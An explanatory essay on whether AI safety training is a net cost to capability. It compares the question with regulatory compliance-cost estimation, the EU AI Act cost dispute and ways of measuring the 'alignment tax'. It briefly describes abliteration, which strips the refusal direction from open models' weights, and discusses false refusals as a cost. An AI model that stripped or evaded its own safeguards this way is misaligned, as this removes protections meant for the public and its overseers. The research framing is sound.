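# Is safety training a net cost to AI capability? What the economics of regulatory compliance suggests

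## Safety training, capability and the comparison with regulation

Safety training teaches an AI model to refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends. AI companies do this routinely, but people disagree about its effects. Some hold that it makes models less capable and drives users away. Others hold that a model that behaves as intended is a better product, so the training has little net downside or even benefits the developer.

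The dispute mostly concerns language models, programs that write text and code in response to requests. Capability here means how well a model can do tasks, and researchers usually measure it with test scores.

### How developers build a language model

Developers start with pretraining, in which they feed the model an enormous amount of text and it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Each error slightly changes the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, states that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

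Pretraining produces a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, says such a model "knows a great deal and can do almost nothing with it on command". A base model asked for the capital of Peru may well continue with more quiz questions, because such questions often appear in lists. To correct this, the developer uses instruction tuning, which involves collecting requests paired with good answers and training the model on them until it responds to a request with something in the form of an answer.

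Next comes reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the usual procedure. The instruction-tuned model writes several answers to the same request, and people rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the model it started as. In symbols, training raises the average value of

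r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to request x, π is the model in training and π₀ the model before this stage. KL is a measure of how far the two models' answers have drifted apart, and β sets how heavily drift counts. The penalty matters for the question of cost. A model that chases the reward without restraint can lose skills it had before, or settle on answers that the reward model overrates.

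InstructGPT, which OpenAI published in 2022, made this procedure famous. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that people preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of much larger base models on instruction-following tasks. So feedback training as a whole can make a model more useful. But this result doesn't show how the safety part alone affects capability, because raters rewarded helpful answers as well as harmless ones.

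Reasoning training is the newest of the main stages. The developer gives the model problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding, and rewards correct results. Models trained this way write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. *What Broke & Why* points out that reinforcement learning cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes, which limits what the method can do by itself.

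Few developers publish how much computing time each stage of training takes, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a model with 32 billion parameters (weights), including all its data and code. Training took about 56 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 chips and would cost about $2.75 million at market rates. Pretraining and its extensions took about 47 of those days, and all later stages, including instruction tuning, preference tuning and reasoning training, took roughly nine. This ratio may not hold for the largest commercial models, whose recent gains have come increasingly from the later stages.

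Safety training has no fixed place in the training sequence, because it uses the same tools as the rest of training. A developer can add examples of good refusals to the instruction data, tell raters to mark down dangerous answers, or reward a reasoning model for consulting a written policy before it replies. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), alignment work on that model ranged from the mix of pretraining data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI also trained the model against an automated attacker that tries to get malicious instructions past it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the company uses a written constitution to guide post-training (all the stages after pretraining), and hires crowd workers to choose between answers and to probe for bad behaviour.

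The effect of safety training on capability is hard to isolate because the same training run teaches a model to be helpful, accurate and harmless. Developers do sometimes keep a "helpful-only" version, without the safeguards, for internal comparison.

The most visible product of safety training is the refusal, a reply in which the model declines some or all of what the user asked. The training is working as planned when the model refuses to give instructions for making a nerve agent. Developers also track false refusals, such as declining to answer a toxicology student's exam question. Many now train models to help as far as the safety policy allows and leave out the dangerous part.

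Safety training is separate from a developer's other safety measures, which are monitoring, testing, release delays, legal compliance, and filters outside the model that screen requests and answers. An argument about the cost of one measure often becomes an argument about the cost of all of them.

### What a benchmark measures

A benchmark is a standard test for models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) divides a benchmark into a task and a metric, which together stand in for some broader phenomenon. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches the correct one exactly. If a model scores two points lower after safety training, two more of its answers in every hundred were marked wrong. This doesn't establish that the model has become worse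 at reasoning, because it may have started to phrase its answers in a way that the scoring program fails to match.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The second figure matters more here because, without an estimate of the noise, nobody can tell a one-point loss from chance. Someone who wants to find that safety training reduces capability, or that it doesn't, can easily interpret the results that way.

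Benchmark scores can also be inflated, because some models have seen the test questions during training. Benchmarks can miss changes in behaviour too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Although this was training for tone, not safety, it shows that steady scores are weak evidence that behavioural training did no damage. Benchmarks can also miss the benefits of safety training. A mathematics test, for example, contains nothing a model would refuse, so it can't measure false refusals or the benefit of correct ones.

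### Why the size of the cost matters

Much of AI policy depends on whether safety training makes models worse at what customers pay for. If it made a model 10% worse at all of those things, a developer that skipped it could offer a better product, and its rivals would feel pressure to skip it too. If it did the product no harm, or improved it, even a selfish developer would do the training without being required to.

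Economists have built formal models of the first story. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) traces them to older work on patent races and to a 2016 model by Armstrong and others, in which the value of arriving first weakens the incentive to be careful. There is also some behavioural evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers competing with an opponent chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. But in that game the unsafe option was faster and offered a chance to catch up, so the experiment shows how people act when safety slows them down and doesn't test whether it does.

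In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, identifies a collective action problem as the main justification, because the danger depends on every leading developer and one that stops alone falls behind. If that happened, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently voiced concern that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

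Anthropic kept as its own plans the safety measures it expects to carry out whatever others do, and turned the more ambitious ones into recommendations for the whole industry. It kept safety training but loosened its promise to pause, which is about the most expensive safety measure there is. This suggests that cost influenced which commitments it kept, though a company's own account of why it loosened a promise should be read with caution.

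Competition can also increase investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells AI access to businesses, which lose money when the AI misbehaves. The businesses will pay more for a safer AI, which gives the provider a reason to invest in safety, and competition among the businesses generally raises that investment. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise acknowledged that the damage a risky release does to trust and reputation might outweigh the short-term pressure to move quickly. It also noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market, so the arguments in both directions rest largely on theory.

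### The factory and the town

The same argument is much older in environmental policy. When a factory's chimney drops soot on the town next door, the residents pay for it in laundry and doctors' bills, which don't appear in the factory's accounts. Economists call this an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the business that produces it. Without regulation, the factory's owner has little reason to clean up. A rule requiring scrubbers imposes a cost on the factory for the benefit of the town.

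For a long time, most economists assumed that pollution rules must be a net cost to a factory. In 1991 Michael Porter of Harvard argued that they might not be, because strict rules can push a firm to find better ways to produce. Soot, for example, is partly fuel that the factory bought and failed to burn, so reducing it can save fuel. Economists still dispute Porter's argument. They have also spent decades developing methods to estimate what a rule costs, and much of that work applies to AI.

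If someone uses an AI model to make fake intimate images of a neighbour, the neighbour is harmed, and neither the developer nor the user pays for that harm. Like the scrubber, safety training that blocks the request prevents the harm at the developer's expense, and much of the benefit goes to a stranger.

### Three questions in one

The question of whether safety training is "a net cost" combines three questions, and people who disagree about it are often answering different ones. The first is whether safety training lowers the model's scores, which a laboratory can test by comparing versions with and without the training. The second is whether it lowers the developer's profit, which depends on wages, computing bills, delay, and whether customers leave or arrive. The third is whether it leaves people as a whole worse off, counting the neighbour in the photograph and everyone whom the model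 wrongly refused to help.

Society does not necessarily gain from more caution. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models investors who ignore the risk they jointly create, and so can build too much AI capacity. But a two-sector version of the model can result in too little AI, and extra spending on checking the AI's work does not necessarily make people better off.

Anthropic's September 2026 release shows how much the three answers can differ. The company sells one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and has filters that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser filters and is available only to vetted users. The example is cleaner than one involving safety training because the two forms have identical weights, so the filters take nothing away from what the model itself can do.

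The filters have some commercial cost for Anthropic, which accepts that they will keep blocking some harmless uses. When the previous version came out, the commentator thezvi wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that it was very obviously the best model available, but listed as one drawback that a weaker model would answer a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions. A biologist who runs into this often enough may switch to a competitor.

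The costs and benefits are different for society. Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. If the filters prevent even one attack with such a weapon, the benefit would far outweigh many lost subscriptions. If they prevent none, society loses whatever the biologist would have done with the answers.

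## How economists estimate the cost of complying with a rule

Lost subscriptions and prevented attacks are hard to price, and governments face the same difficulty whenever they write a rule. US agencies, for example, must estimate the cost of every major rule before issuing it. Economists have learned a lot from decades of these estimates, including how they go wrong.

### The kinds of cost

The OECD (2014), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, wrote a guide for officials that sorts the costs of a rule into categories. If a rule requires a factory to install a scrubber, the forms and records the factory must produce are administrative burdens. The scrubber, the wages of the people who run it and any consultants' fees are substantive compliance costs. The government's spending on inspectors is an enforcement cost. The OECD groups all three categories as compliance costs.

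The other categories are harder to measure. If the factory borrows to buy the scrubber, the interest is a financing cost. If it raises its prices and some customers switch to a product they like less, their loss is an indirect cost. A few rules are big enough to affect national output or employment. Some payments only shift existing costs. An inspection fee, for instance, moves the cost of the inspector from the taxpayer to the factory and adds nothing to the total.

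Most of this carries over to an AI company, even when its safety training is voluntary. A report to a regulator is an administrative burden. Substantive costs include the wages of people who write examples of good refusals and the computing time to train on them. A biologist who gets a false refusal and settles for a weaker model bears an indirect cost.

A loss of capability fits awkwardly into the scheme because it is damage to the product, not a direct expense. The nearest equivalent in environmental policy is disrupted production, such as when a scrubber slows a factory down. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) reports that US agencies always count equipment and running costs but never count disrupted production, the distraction of managers or any innovation that the rule stimulates. An agency that applied its normal method to safety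 training would therefore miss the main cost that critics allege and one of the main benefits that defenders claim.

### The steps of an assessment

The analyst first gets a rough idea of how large the costs could be, because a minor rule doesn't justify an expensive study. The analyst next chooses data and methods, sets the baseline, and estimates each cost, then tests the result under different assumptions and publishes it. Some years later, somebody should compare the estimate with the actual costs.

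The cost of a rule is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it, which is the baseline. Before a rule takes effect, the analyst has to imagine both. Afterwards, the analyst can observe what happened with the rule but still can't observe the baseline, so even a backward-looking estimate is partly guesswork. An AI laboratory has an advantage because it can compare versions of a model with and without safety training, but it can't do the same for its sales, since it sells into only one market.

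A good baseline includes the business-as-usual share of a requirement, meaning whatever firms would have done without the rule. Suppose a factory plans to replace its old furnace next year, and a new emissions rule makes it do so now. Only the cost of buying the furnace a year early counts as a cost of the rule. If the new furnace also burns less fuel, economists subtract that saving from the gross cost to get the net cost. The OECD advises officials to report the full purchase price alongside the reduced figure, since a firm that is short of cash still has to pay the whole amount.

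One-off and recurring costs need a common unit. The British government's method, which the OECD reproduces, turns all the costs over the life of a rule into an equal annual amount:

annual cost = PV ÷ a, where a = ((1 + r) ÷ r) × (1 − 1 ÷ (1 + r)^t)

PV is the present value of the costs (their total after marking down later ones), r is the yearly discount rate and t is the number of years. If a developer spends €100,000 today on a testing system that lasts ten years, and the discount rate is 5%, then a is about 8.1 and the annual cost is about €12,300. Comparing the full €100,000 with a single year's revenue overstates the system's annual cost by a factor of about eight.

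The analyst then scales the estimate from one firm to all the firms affected. The OECD warns that officials often estimate the number of firms affected less accurately than the cost per firm. Analysts can test how much such errors matter with a sensitivity analysis, changing the uncertain assumptions one at a time and seeing how much the total changes.

### Engineering estimates, surveys and statistics

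In an engineering estimate, the analyst breaks compliance down into tasks and purchases and prices each one. For office work, this means multiplying the time a task takes by an hourly wage, and some governments publish standard times for common tasks. Analysts can use this method before a rule exists, and others can check their calculations. But they can only price the ways of complying that they already know about, so the estimate misses cheaper ones that firms discover later. It also misses side effects such as slower production.

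The alternative is to ask the firms, which know their own operations far better than officials do. But firms also know that a high estimate may stop the rule. The OECD notes that this gives them a reason to overstate costs, while campaigners for the rule have a reason to understate them. *Do Regulatory Agencies Overestimate the Compliance Costs of Their Regulations*, a review of estimates by US agencies, found that analysts often extrapolate from extremely small samples and that firms' data are often confidential, so outsiders can't verify them. Even honest firms struggle to separate what they spend because of a rule from what they would have spent anyway.

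Econometric estimates use statistics on many firms, places or years to see how total costs or output change as compliance spending changes. They can capture side effects that don't appear on any invoice, but the results vary widely. Harrington and colleagues cite one study of the steel industry in which an extra dollar of reported pollution spending was associated with as much as $12 of extra total cost. Another study, of 11 industries, found an increase of 80 cents, which would mean that firms recovered part of the money elsewhere in production. The method needs a lot of past data and usually lumps many rules together. Firms that spend heavily on compliance may also differ from the rest in ways the statistics don't capture. Data on safety training are even more limited, because there are few leading developers.

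Economists simulate all sectors of the economy together to estimate how a rule's effects spread through it, which none of the three methods does. Two such studies estimated that the long-run social cost of US regulation was 30–50% higher than what firms spent directly, but as of 1999 nobody had tested these models against real outcomes.

### What would the EU's AI Act cost?

A dispute over the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act shows how much cost estimates depend on the baseline and on the number of systems covered. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to manage workers or schools use to assess students.

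Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) made an engineering estimate for the Commission in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, a project led by the Brussels research institute CEPS. They estimated how many minutes of work each of five planned requirements would create for an average system. The requirements covered training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy. The work came to about 343 hours, or €10,977 at €32 an hour. Extra staff, security testing and data added €18,300, for a total of €29,277. This was 17.2% of the €170,000 that they assumed an average system costs to develop.

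A few months later, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (Mueller, 2021). It made the far more alarming prediction that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%.

The €31 billion figure can be reconstructed from the higher of two market forecasts used by Renda and colleagues, in which Europe invests about €182 billion in AI from 2021 to 2025. Multiplying that by 17.2% gives €31.3 billion. CEPS objected to this calculation in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) because it applies the cost to all AI systems, while the study had assumed that only 10% would fall under the requirements. The calculation also assumes that firms were doing nothing already to make their systems accurate or to keep records.

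Both corrections fit into one line:

cost as a share of all AI investment = 17.2% × share of systems covered × (1 − business-as-usual share)

If the rules cover 10% of systems, the cost is 1.7% of all AI investment. Renda and colleagues expected firms to be doing about 36% of the required work anyway by 2025, which lowers the cost to 1.1%. The table shows the same calculation for other levels of coverage. Its last column uses the study's year-by-year figures, in which the share of required work that firms would do anyway rises from about 9% to 36%.

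| Share of AI systems covered | Share of all AI investment, if firms do nothing already | Five-year cost, if firms do nothing already | Five-year cost after the business-as-usual share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.9% | €1.6 billion | €1.2 billion |
| 10% | 1.7% | €3.1 billion | €2.4 billion |
| 15% | 2.6% | €4.7 billion | €3.6 billion |
| 35% | 6.0% | €11.0 billion | €8.5 billion |
| 100% | 17.2% | €31.3 billion | €24.2 billion |

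The Commission expected coverage of 5% to 15%. The 35% row is based on another of the think tank's claims, that about 35% of the economy by value lies in high-risk sectors. CEPS replied that the Act covers particular uses, not whole sectors. In education, for instance, it would cover only systems that assess students or determine who gets access. Even at 35%, the cost is about a third of the headline figure.

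The Commission, working from the same study, estimated the cost at 6–10% of the development cost of a covered system. It left out the €10,733 for robustness and accuracy, reasoning that any competent firm checks whether its product works, and assigned the €7,764 for human oversight to the businesses that use the system. It then cut the remaining €10,000 or so by about a third to account for other things firms would do anyway. The Commission rounded the result to 4–5% of the development cost, and an outside check of the system would add another 2–5%. Leaving out robustness and accuracy is a reasonable judgement about business as usual, but assigning oversight to users doesn't reduce the total cost, because they still have to pay for it.

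CEPS was right about the €31 billion, but its own numbers are less certain than they look. The 10% coverage is an assumption, and the 36% is largely one too. The team ranked industries by how much data they use, assumed that the best-prepared would save half the cost, and assumed that the others would close the gap to varying degrees by 2025. The 17% excludes external lawyers and certification. The study estimated certification separately at 10–14% of development cost, and adding the top of that range gives 31% for a covered system, or about 3% of all AI investment at 10% coverage. The study also compares what it calls an annual cost with a one-time development cost, so a system that stays in use for years could cost more to keep compliant than the percentage suggests.

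Averages also hide how much a rule costs the firms it affects most. The think tank warned that a small business could face costs of up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS traced this figure to its own estimate for a new quality management system (a company's documented procedures for checking its products), which was up to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. CEPS replied that only a firm without such a system would pay the full amount, and that the firm could then use the system for later products. Both points are true, but a start-up with a single €170,000 product would still have serious difficulty paying for the system.

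Neither side estimated the indirect costs. According to ITIF's summary of the think tank's report (2021), the estimate excludes deterred investment and entrepreneurs moving to other countries. These costs could be large, which is a reason to look for better evidence, but they don't justify applying the compliance cost of high-risk systems to systems that aren't high-risk.

The €31 billion figure was still in use in March 2026, when Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, wrote *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (2026), an article about the Act. The text below that headline gives the association's own estimate of €3.3 billion a year.

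Nobody can yet check these forecasts against experience, because the rules they cover have not taken effect. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending law came into force on 27 July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from the law firm Cuatrecasas, says the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay was partly to give companies the technical standards before they must comply. Other parts of the Act do apply. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists new bans from 2 December 2026 on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people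 without their consent. The 2021 figures don't cover the Act's separate duties on developers of general-purpose models.

### How forecasts compare with later costs

Older rules offer a better test. Harrington and colleagues compared forecasts with later estimates for 25 environmental and workplace-safety rules, most of them American. They called a forecast accurate if the later estimate fell within the forecast's error range, or within 25% of the forecast if the agency had given a single number. The forecast of total cost was too high for 12 rules, accurate for five and too low for two, and they couldn't tell for the other six.

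Technical progress explains part of this. When the United States limited sulphur dioxide from power stations, analysts expected scrubbers to remove 80–85% of the gas, but they removed about 95%. Plants also found that they could blend in far more low-sulphur coal than expected. Agencies overestimated costs most consistently for rules that use economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, doing so for seven of the eight studied. But technical progress doesn't always happen when expected. Officials thought new smelting technologies would reduce workers' exposure to lead, but years later these were still not widely used, and the one US smelter using a promising process went bankrupt.

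A less flattering reason is that some rules achieved less than planned. Spending under a 1976 standard for coke ovens came in far below the forecast, mainly because many firms didn't fully comply. When measured per unit of pollution removed, costs were underestimated by the two main federal agencies about as often as they were overestimated. Similarly, lower spending on AI safety training doesn't mean safety has become cheaper if a developer halves its spending and the model then helps with twice as many harmful requests.

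Inaccurate baselines also caused errors. Forecasts for the sulphur dioxide rules left out about two million tons of reductions that would have happened anyway, largely because railway deregulation made low-sulphur coal cheaper to ship. Errors also arise because agencies often soften a rule after industry comments without updating the estimate, and some deliberately calculate the highest plausible cost instead of the most likely one.

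Later reviews mostly reach the same conclusion. The Smart Prosperity Institute (2018), a Canadian research group, found that forecasters tend to overestimate the private costs of environmental rules. But forecasters can overestimate most costs without being biased. If ten rules are each forecast to cost €10 million, and nine end up costing €8 million and one €28 million, then nine forecasts were too high but the total of €100 million was right. Unbiased forecasts will produce this pattern when a few rules cost far more than expected and most cost somewhat less. The record of overestimates therefore doesn't mean that every alarming estimate of the cost of AI safety will prove too high.

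### Compliance across the whole economy

The studies above look at one rule or one group of rules. *Regulatory compliance costs and productivity* (2026), an OECD working paper, instead estimates how much of all paid work goes into compliance. It rates how important regulatory tasks are in each occupation, then combines those ratings with data on employment and wages. In the United States, compliance tasks accounted for 4.0% of wages in 2012 and 4.2% in 2024. The Australian share stayed at about 4.5%. For Europe, the paper uses a measure based on employment, which rose from 3.7% in 2011 to 3.9% in 2023.

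They also compared US states over time and found that the national increase in compliance work is associated with a 0.5% decline in labour productivity. This is more than double the direct effect expected from moving 0.2% of the wage bill into compliance. Compliance work may get in the way of other work, or the states where it grew fastest may have had other problems. A correlation between states can't fully separate these explanations.

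The 4.2% is also a gross figure. A bank would employ some people to check for fraud even if no law required it, so regulation doesn't cause all of the total, and the measure doesn't subtract the benefits of the rules. It leaves out equipment costs and any decline in product quality. An AI company could calculate the same kind of figure from its payroll, but that wouldn't show whether safety training had made its model worse at mathematics.

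### Questions to ask about any claimed cost of AI safety

The same problems come up when people put a number on the cost of AI safety. These questions catch most of them.

1. Which measure does the number refer to? Safety training, an external filter and a three-month release delay have very different costs.
2. What is the baseline? A comparison with a helpful-only version of the same model says much more than one with a competitor's model, which differs in many other ways.
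3. How much of this would the developer have done anyway? Customers want a model that follows instructions and doesn't embarrass them, so part of the training would happen without any concern for safety.
4. What share of models, users or requests does the cost apply to? A 10% loss on 2% of requests is a loss of 0.2% overall, though it may matter a great deal to the people who make those requests.
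5. Who pays? A cost to the developer may be a gain to somebody else, and a cost that moves from the developer to its customers hasn't gone away.
6. Is it gross or net? If the same training also made the model more reliable, the developer's gain from that has to come off.
7. What is the percentage a percentage of, and over what period? Test scores, development budgets and yearly revenue are not interchangeable.
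8. Who supplied the figures, and what would they gain from a high or a low one?
9. How far does the answer move when the shakiest assumption changes? In the AI Act dispute, one assumption about coverage changed the result tenfold.
10. Is it a forecast or a measurement? If somebody measured it, did the safety measure also do its job?

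## What the alignment tax is and how to measure it

The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the loss in performance, or the extra money or time, that comes with an aligned AI system compared with an otherwise similar unaligned one. Like the cost of a regulation, it is measured against a baseline, so two researchers can test the same model and report a positive tax and a negative one because they chose different baselines.

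### From a development delay to a test score

The idea of an alignment tax started as a claim about development time. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that an aligned system takes longer to build because it needs extra code and testing. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) He compared two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to have more than a 25% chance of success, while the other takes every possible shortcut. He expected the careful project to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever was less. His evidence came from other kinds of engineering, such as NASA software that was almost free of bugs but cost 100 times as much per line. Nobody had built either kind of AI, so the delay couldn't be measured.

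Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, who credited Yudkowsky with the idea. Christiano described a tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and having one that is competent. He called the tax "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

According to LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, Christiano saw two ways to deal with the tax. Companies and governments can pay it by holding a system back until it is aligned. Researchers can reduce it, perhaps by making today's algorithms easier to align or by advancing other kinds of AI that are easier to align, such as systems whose beliefs people can read.

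Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic measured the alignment tax experimentally in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They compared aligned models' scores with those of "raw or unaligned models", allowing for the possibility that alignment could raise scores as well as lower them. They found no significant tax for larger models. But their alignment method was a written prompt, or training that made the model act as if it had read the prompt. This is much milder than modern safety training, so we can't infer much about current models from the result.

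Later researchers have disagreed about whether a bonus is possible. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss of general performance that safety fine-tuning will "inevitably" cause. No experiment could find a negative tax under that definition. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss. That seems clearly better, since people disagree about the sign of the tax.

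### Performance, development and time to deployment

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, split the tax into three parts in a 2022 post, *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is how much worse an aligned model performs than an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment, such as researchers' time, computing and payments to people who rate answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one aligned enough to release.

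Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had already drawn a similar distinction between performance, cost and date, and explained why it matters. If the first project to reach some level of AI gains a decisive lead, a system that is twice as capable and half as expensive but arrives 100 days late would still lose. If AI instead spreads through the economy over decades, the delay hardly matters, and people choose systems based on price and quality.

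Leike also estimated that developing InstructGPT probably cost roughly 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model underneath it, and that most of this cost didn't depend on the model's size. The alignment work took about nine months for GPT-3, but by the time of his post OpenAI could produce a pretty good model within three by reusing data and code. These figures cover all the training that made the model follow instructions, so they overstate the cost of safety training alone.

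A developer can often lower one of these taxes by raising another, for example by spending more on training data to avoid a loss of performance. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also counts a technique's complexity as part of its safety tax, because developers are more likely to adopt techniques that fit into their existing training. The method it tests adds synthetic text to the pretraining data and needs no new algorithm.

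### Measuring lost performance in computing power

Researchers usually measure a performance tax in benchmark points, which are hard to convert into money. Leike suggested measuring the tax as the percentage of extra compute the aligned model needs at inference time to match the baseline's performance.

One way to spend the extra computing is to sample several answers to the same request and keep the best. If every answer takes the same amount of computing and choosing between them is free, then

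tax = share of tasks that need extra answers × (answers per task − 1)

A model that always needs two answers to match the baseline has a tax of 100% × (2 − 1) = 100%. A model that needs four answers on 10% of tasks and one on the rest has a tax of 10% × (4 − 1) = 30%. On 100 tasks, the second model produces 40 answers for the 10 hard tasks and 90 for the other 90, for a total of 130, compared with 100 for the baseline.

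Leike's post gives 40% for the second case by multiplying 4 by 10%. This counts all four answers as extra, although the model would have produced one of them anyway. By the same method, always sampling two answers would be a 200% tax, but the post gives 100%. The 40% would be right only if the model discarded its first answer and then sampled four new ones.

By this measure, losses of very different sizes in benchmark points can amount to the same tax. Suppose a program can check answers perfectly, and each attempt at a problem has the same independent chance of success. If safety training lowers a model's success rate from 75% to 50%, two attempts bring it back to 75%, because both attempts fail only a quarter of the time. If the rate falls from 99% to 90%, two attempts also restore it. The tax is 100% for both the 25-point loss and the nine-point loss, because each doubles the number of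 attempts needed.

The developer can lower the tax by checking the first answer before asking for another. The model then makes a second attempt only on the problems it failed, which is half of them in the first example and a tenth in the second, so the taxes fall to 50% and 10%. The size of the tax therefore depends partly on how well the developer uses the extra computing.

A model that fails a problem once is more likely to fail it again, so real attempts aren't independent and the true tax is higher. Many tasks also have no reliable checker. A program can test whether code runs, but choosing the best of four essays takes a person or another model, and either can choose badly. If a model refuses a legitimate request every time, sampling more answers can't recover the loss, and the tax on that request has no finite value.

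### Which model to compare with

The simplest baseline is the raw pretrained model. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses this definition:

tax = score of the pretrained model − score of the safety-trained model

The tax is positive if capability falls and negative if it rises. It is hard to isolate because developers usually do much more to a pretrained model than safety training. Instruction tuning, for example, counts as business as usual because developers would do it anyway.

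Against this baseline, Leike judged the tax on usability to be "quite significantly negative" for most uses. People preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even though GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Other tests suggest that alignment does reduce performance. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026), which compares 120 pairs of base and aligned models, cites evidence that base models do better on reasoning benchmarks and that post-training makes models worse calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches their accuracy less well.

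A helpful-only model is a better baseline because it has had the rest of the training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI made one from GPT-4o. OpenAI removed safety-related requests and refusals from the post-training data, then trained the model against a reward model to answer every query. The result isn't quite the released model minus its safety training, because it had extra training to comply with requests.

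Outsiders rarely have access to a helpful-only model, so some make a substitute. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) did this with four openly available models, altering their weights to remove the internal direction associated with refusal. This technique, called abliteration, leaves most of a model's capabilities intact. But if safety training had made the original model worse at mathematics, abliteration might not repair the damage. Both versions would then score badly, and the comparison would miss the tax.

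Another baseline is a helpful-only model given the same amount of training on something unrelated to safety. Almost any further training can make a model forget some of what it knew. If 10,000 examples of cookery advice lower its mathematics score by as much as 10,000 examples of good refusals, safety isn't the cause of the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models lost less reasoning ability when safety examples were rewritten to be closer to the text the model would produce itself. This is some indirect evidence that part of the tax comes from unfamiliar training text rather than the safety lesson. A proper test would need a matched group of models trained on equally unfamiliar text about something else.

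The table uses invented scores to show how much the choice matters. In each row, the safety-trained model scores 70.

| Baseline | Baseline's score | Tax in points | Apparent conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw pretrained model | 52 | −18 | Safety training greatly improves the model |
| Helpful-only model | 71 | 1 | Safety training slightly harms it |
| Helpful-only model after the same amount of unrelated training | 69 | −1 | Safety training does less harm than other training |

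All three figures are correct, but the −18 mostly reflects instruction tuning and is almost no evidence about the effect of safety training. A developer deciding whether to add a safety stage should compare against the helpful-only model, because the one-point loss matters to the developer whatever its cause. A researcher who wants to know whether safety and capability conflict also needs the comparison with unrelated training. In this case, it shows that further training lowers the score by two points and the safety content raises it by one.

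The same problem arises with models that have had reasoning training. In *Safety Tax* (2025), reasoning training improved the models' reasoning, and safety training afterwards made it worse. The tax is positive when measured from just before the safety training. But using a baseline from before the reasoning training would make it negative whenever the gain was larger than the loss, even though the safety training did not cause the gain.

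### The tax as an angle

All these measures require researchers to train the model and then test it. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) proposes a definition that researchers could in principle apply before safety training starts.

At each layer, a language model represents text as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Young assumes that concepts correspond to directions in this space, so that moving the point in one direction makes the model's behaviour safer and moving it in another makes the model better at, say, algebra. The capability direction is the one in which a small movement raises the relevant score most.

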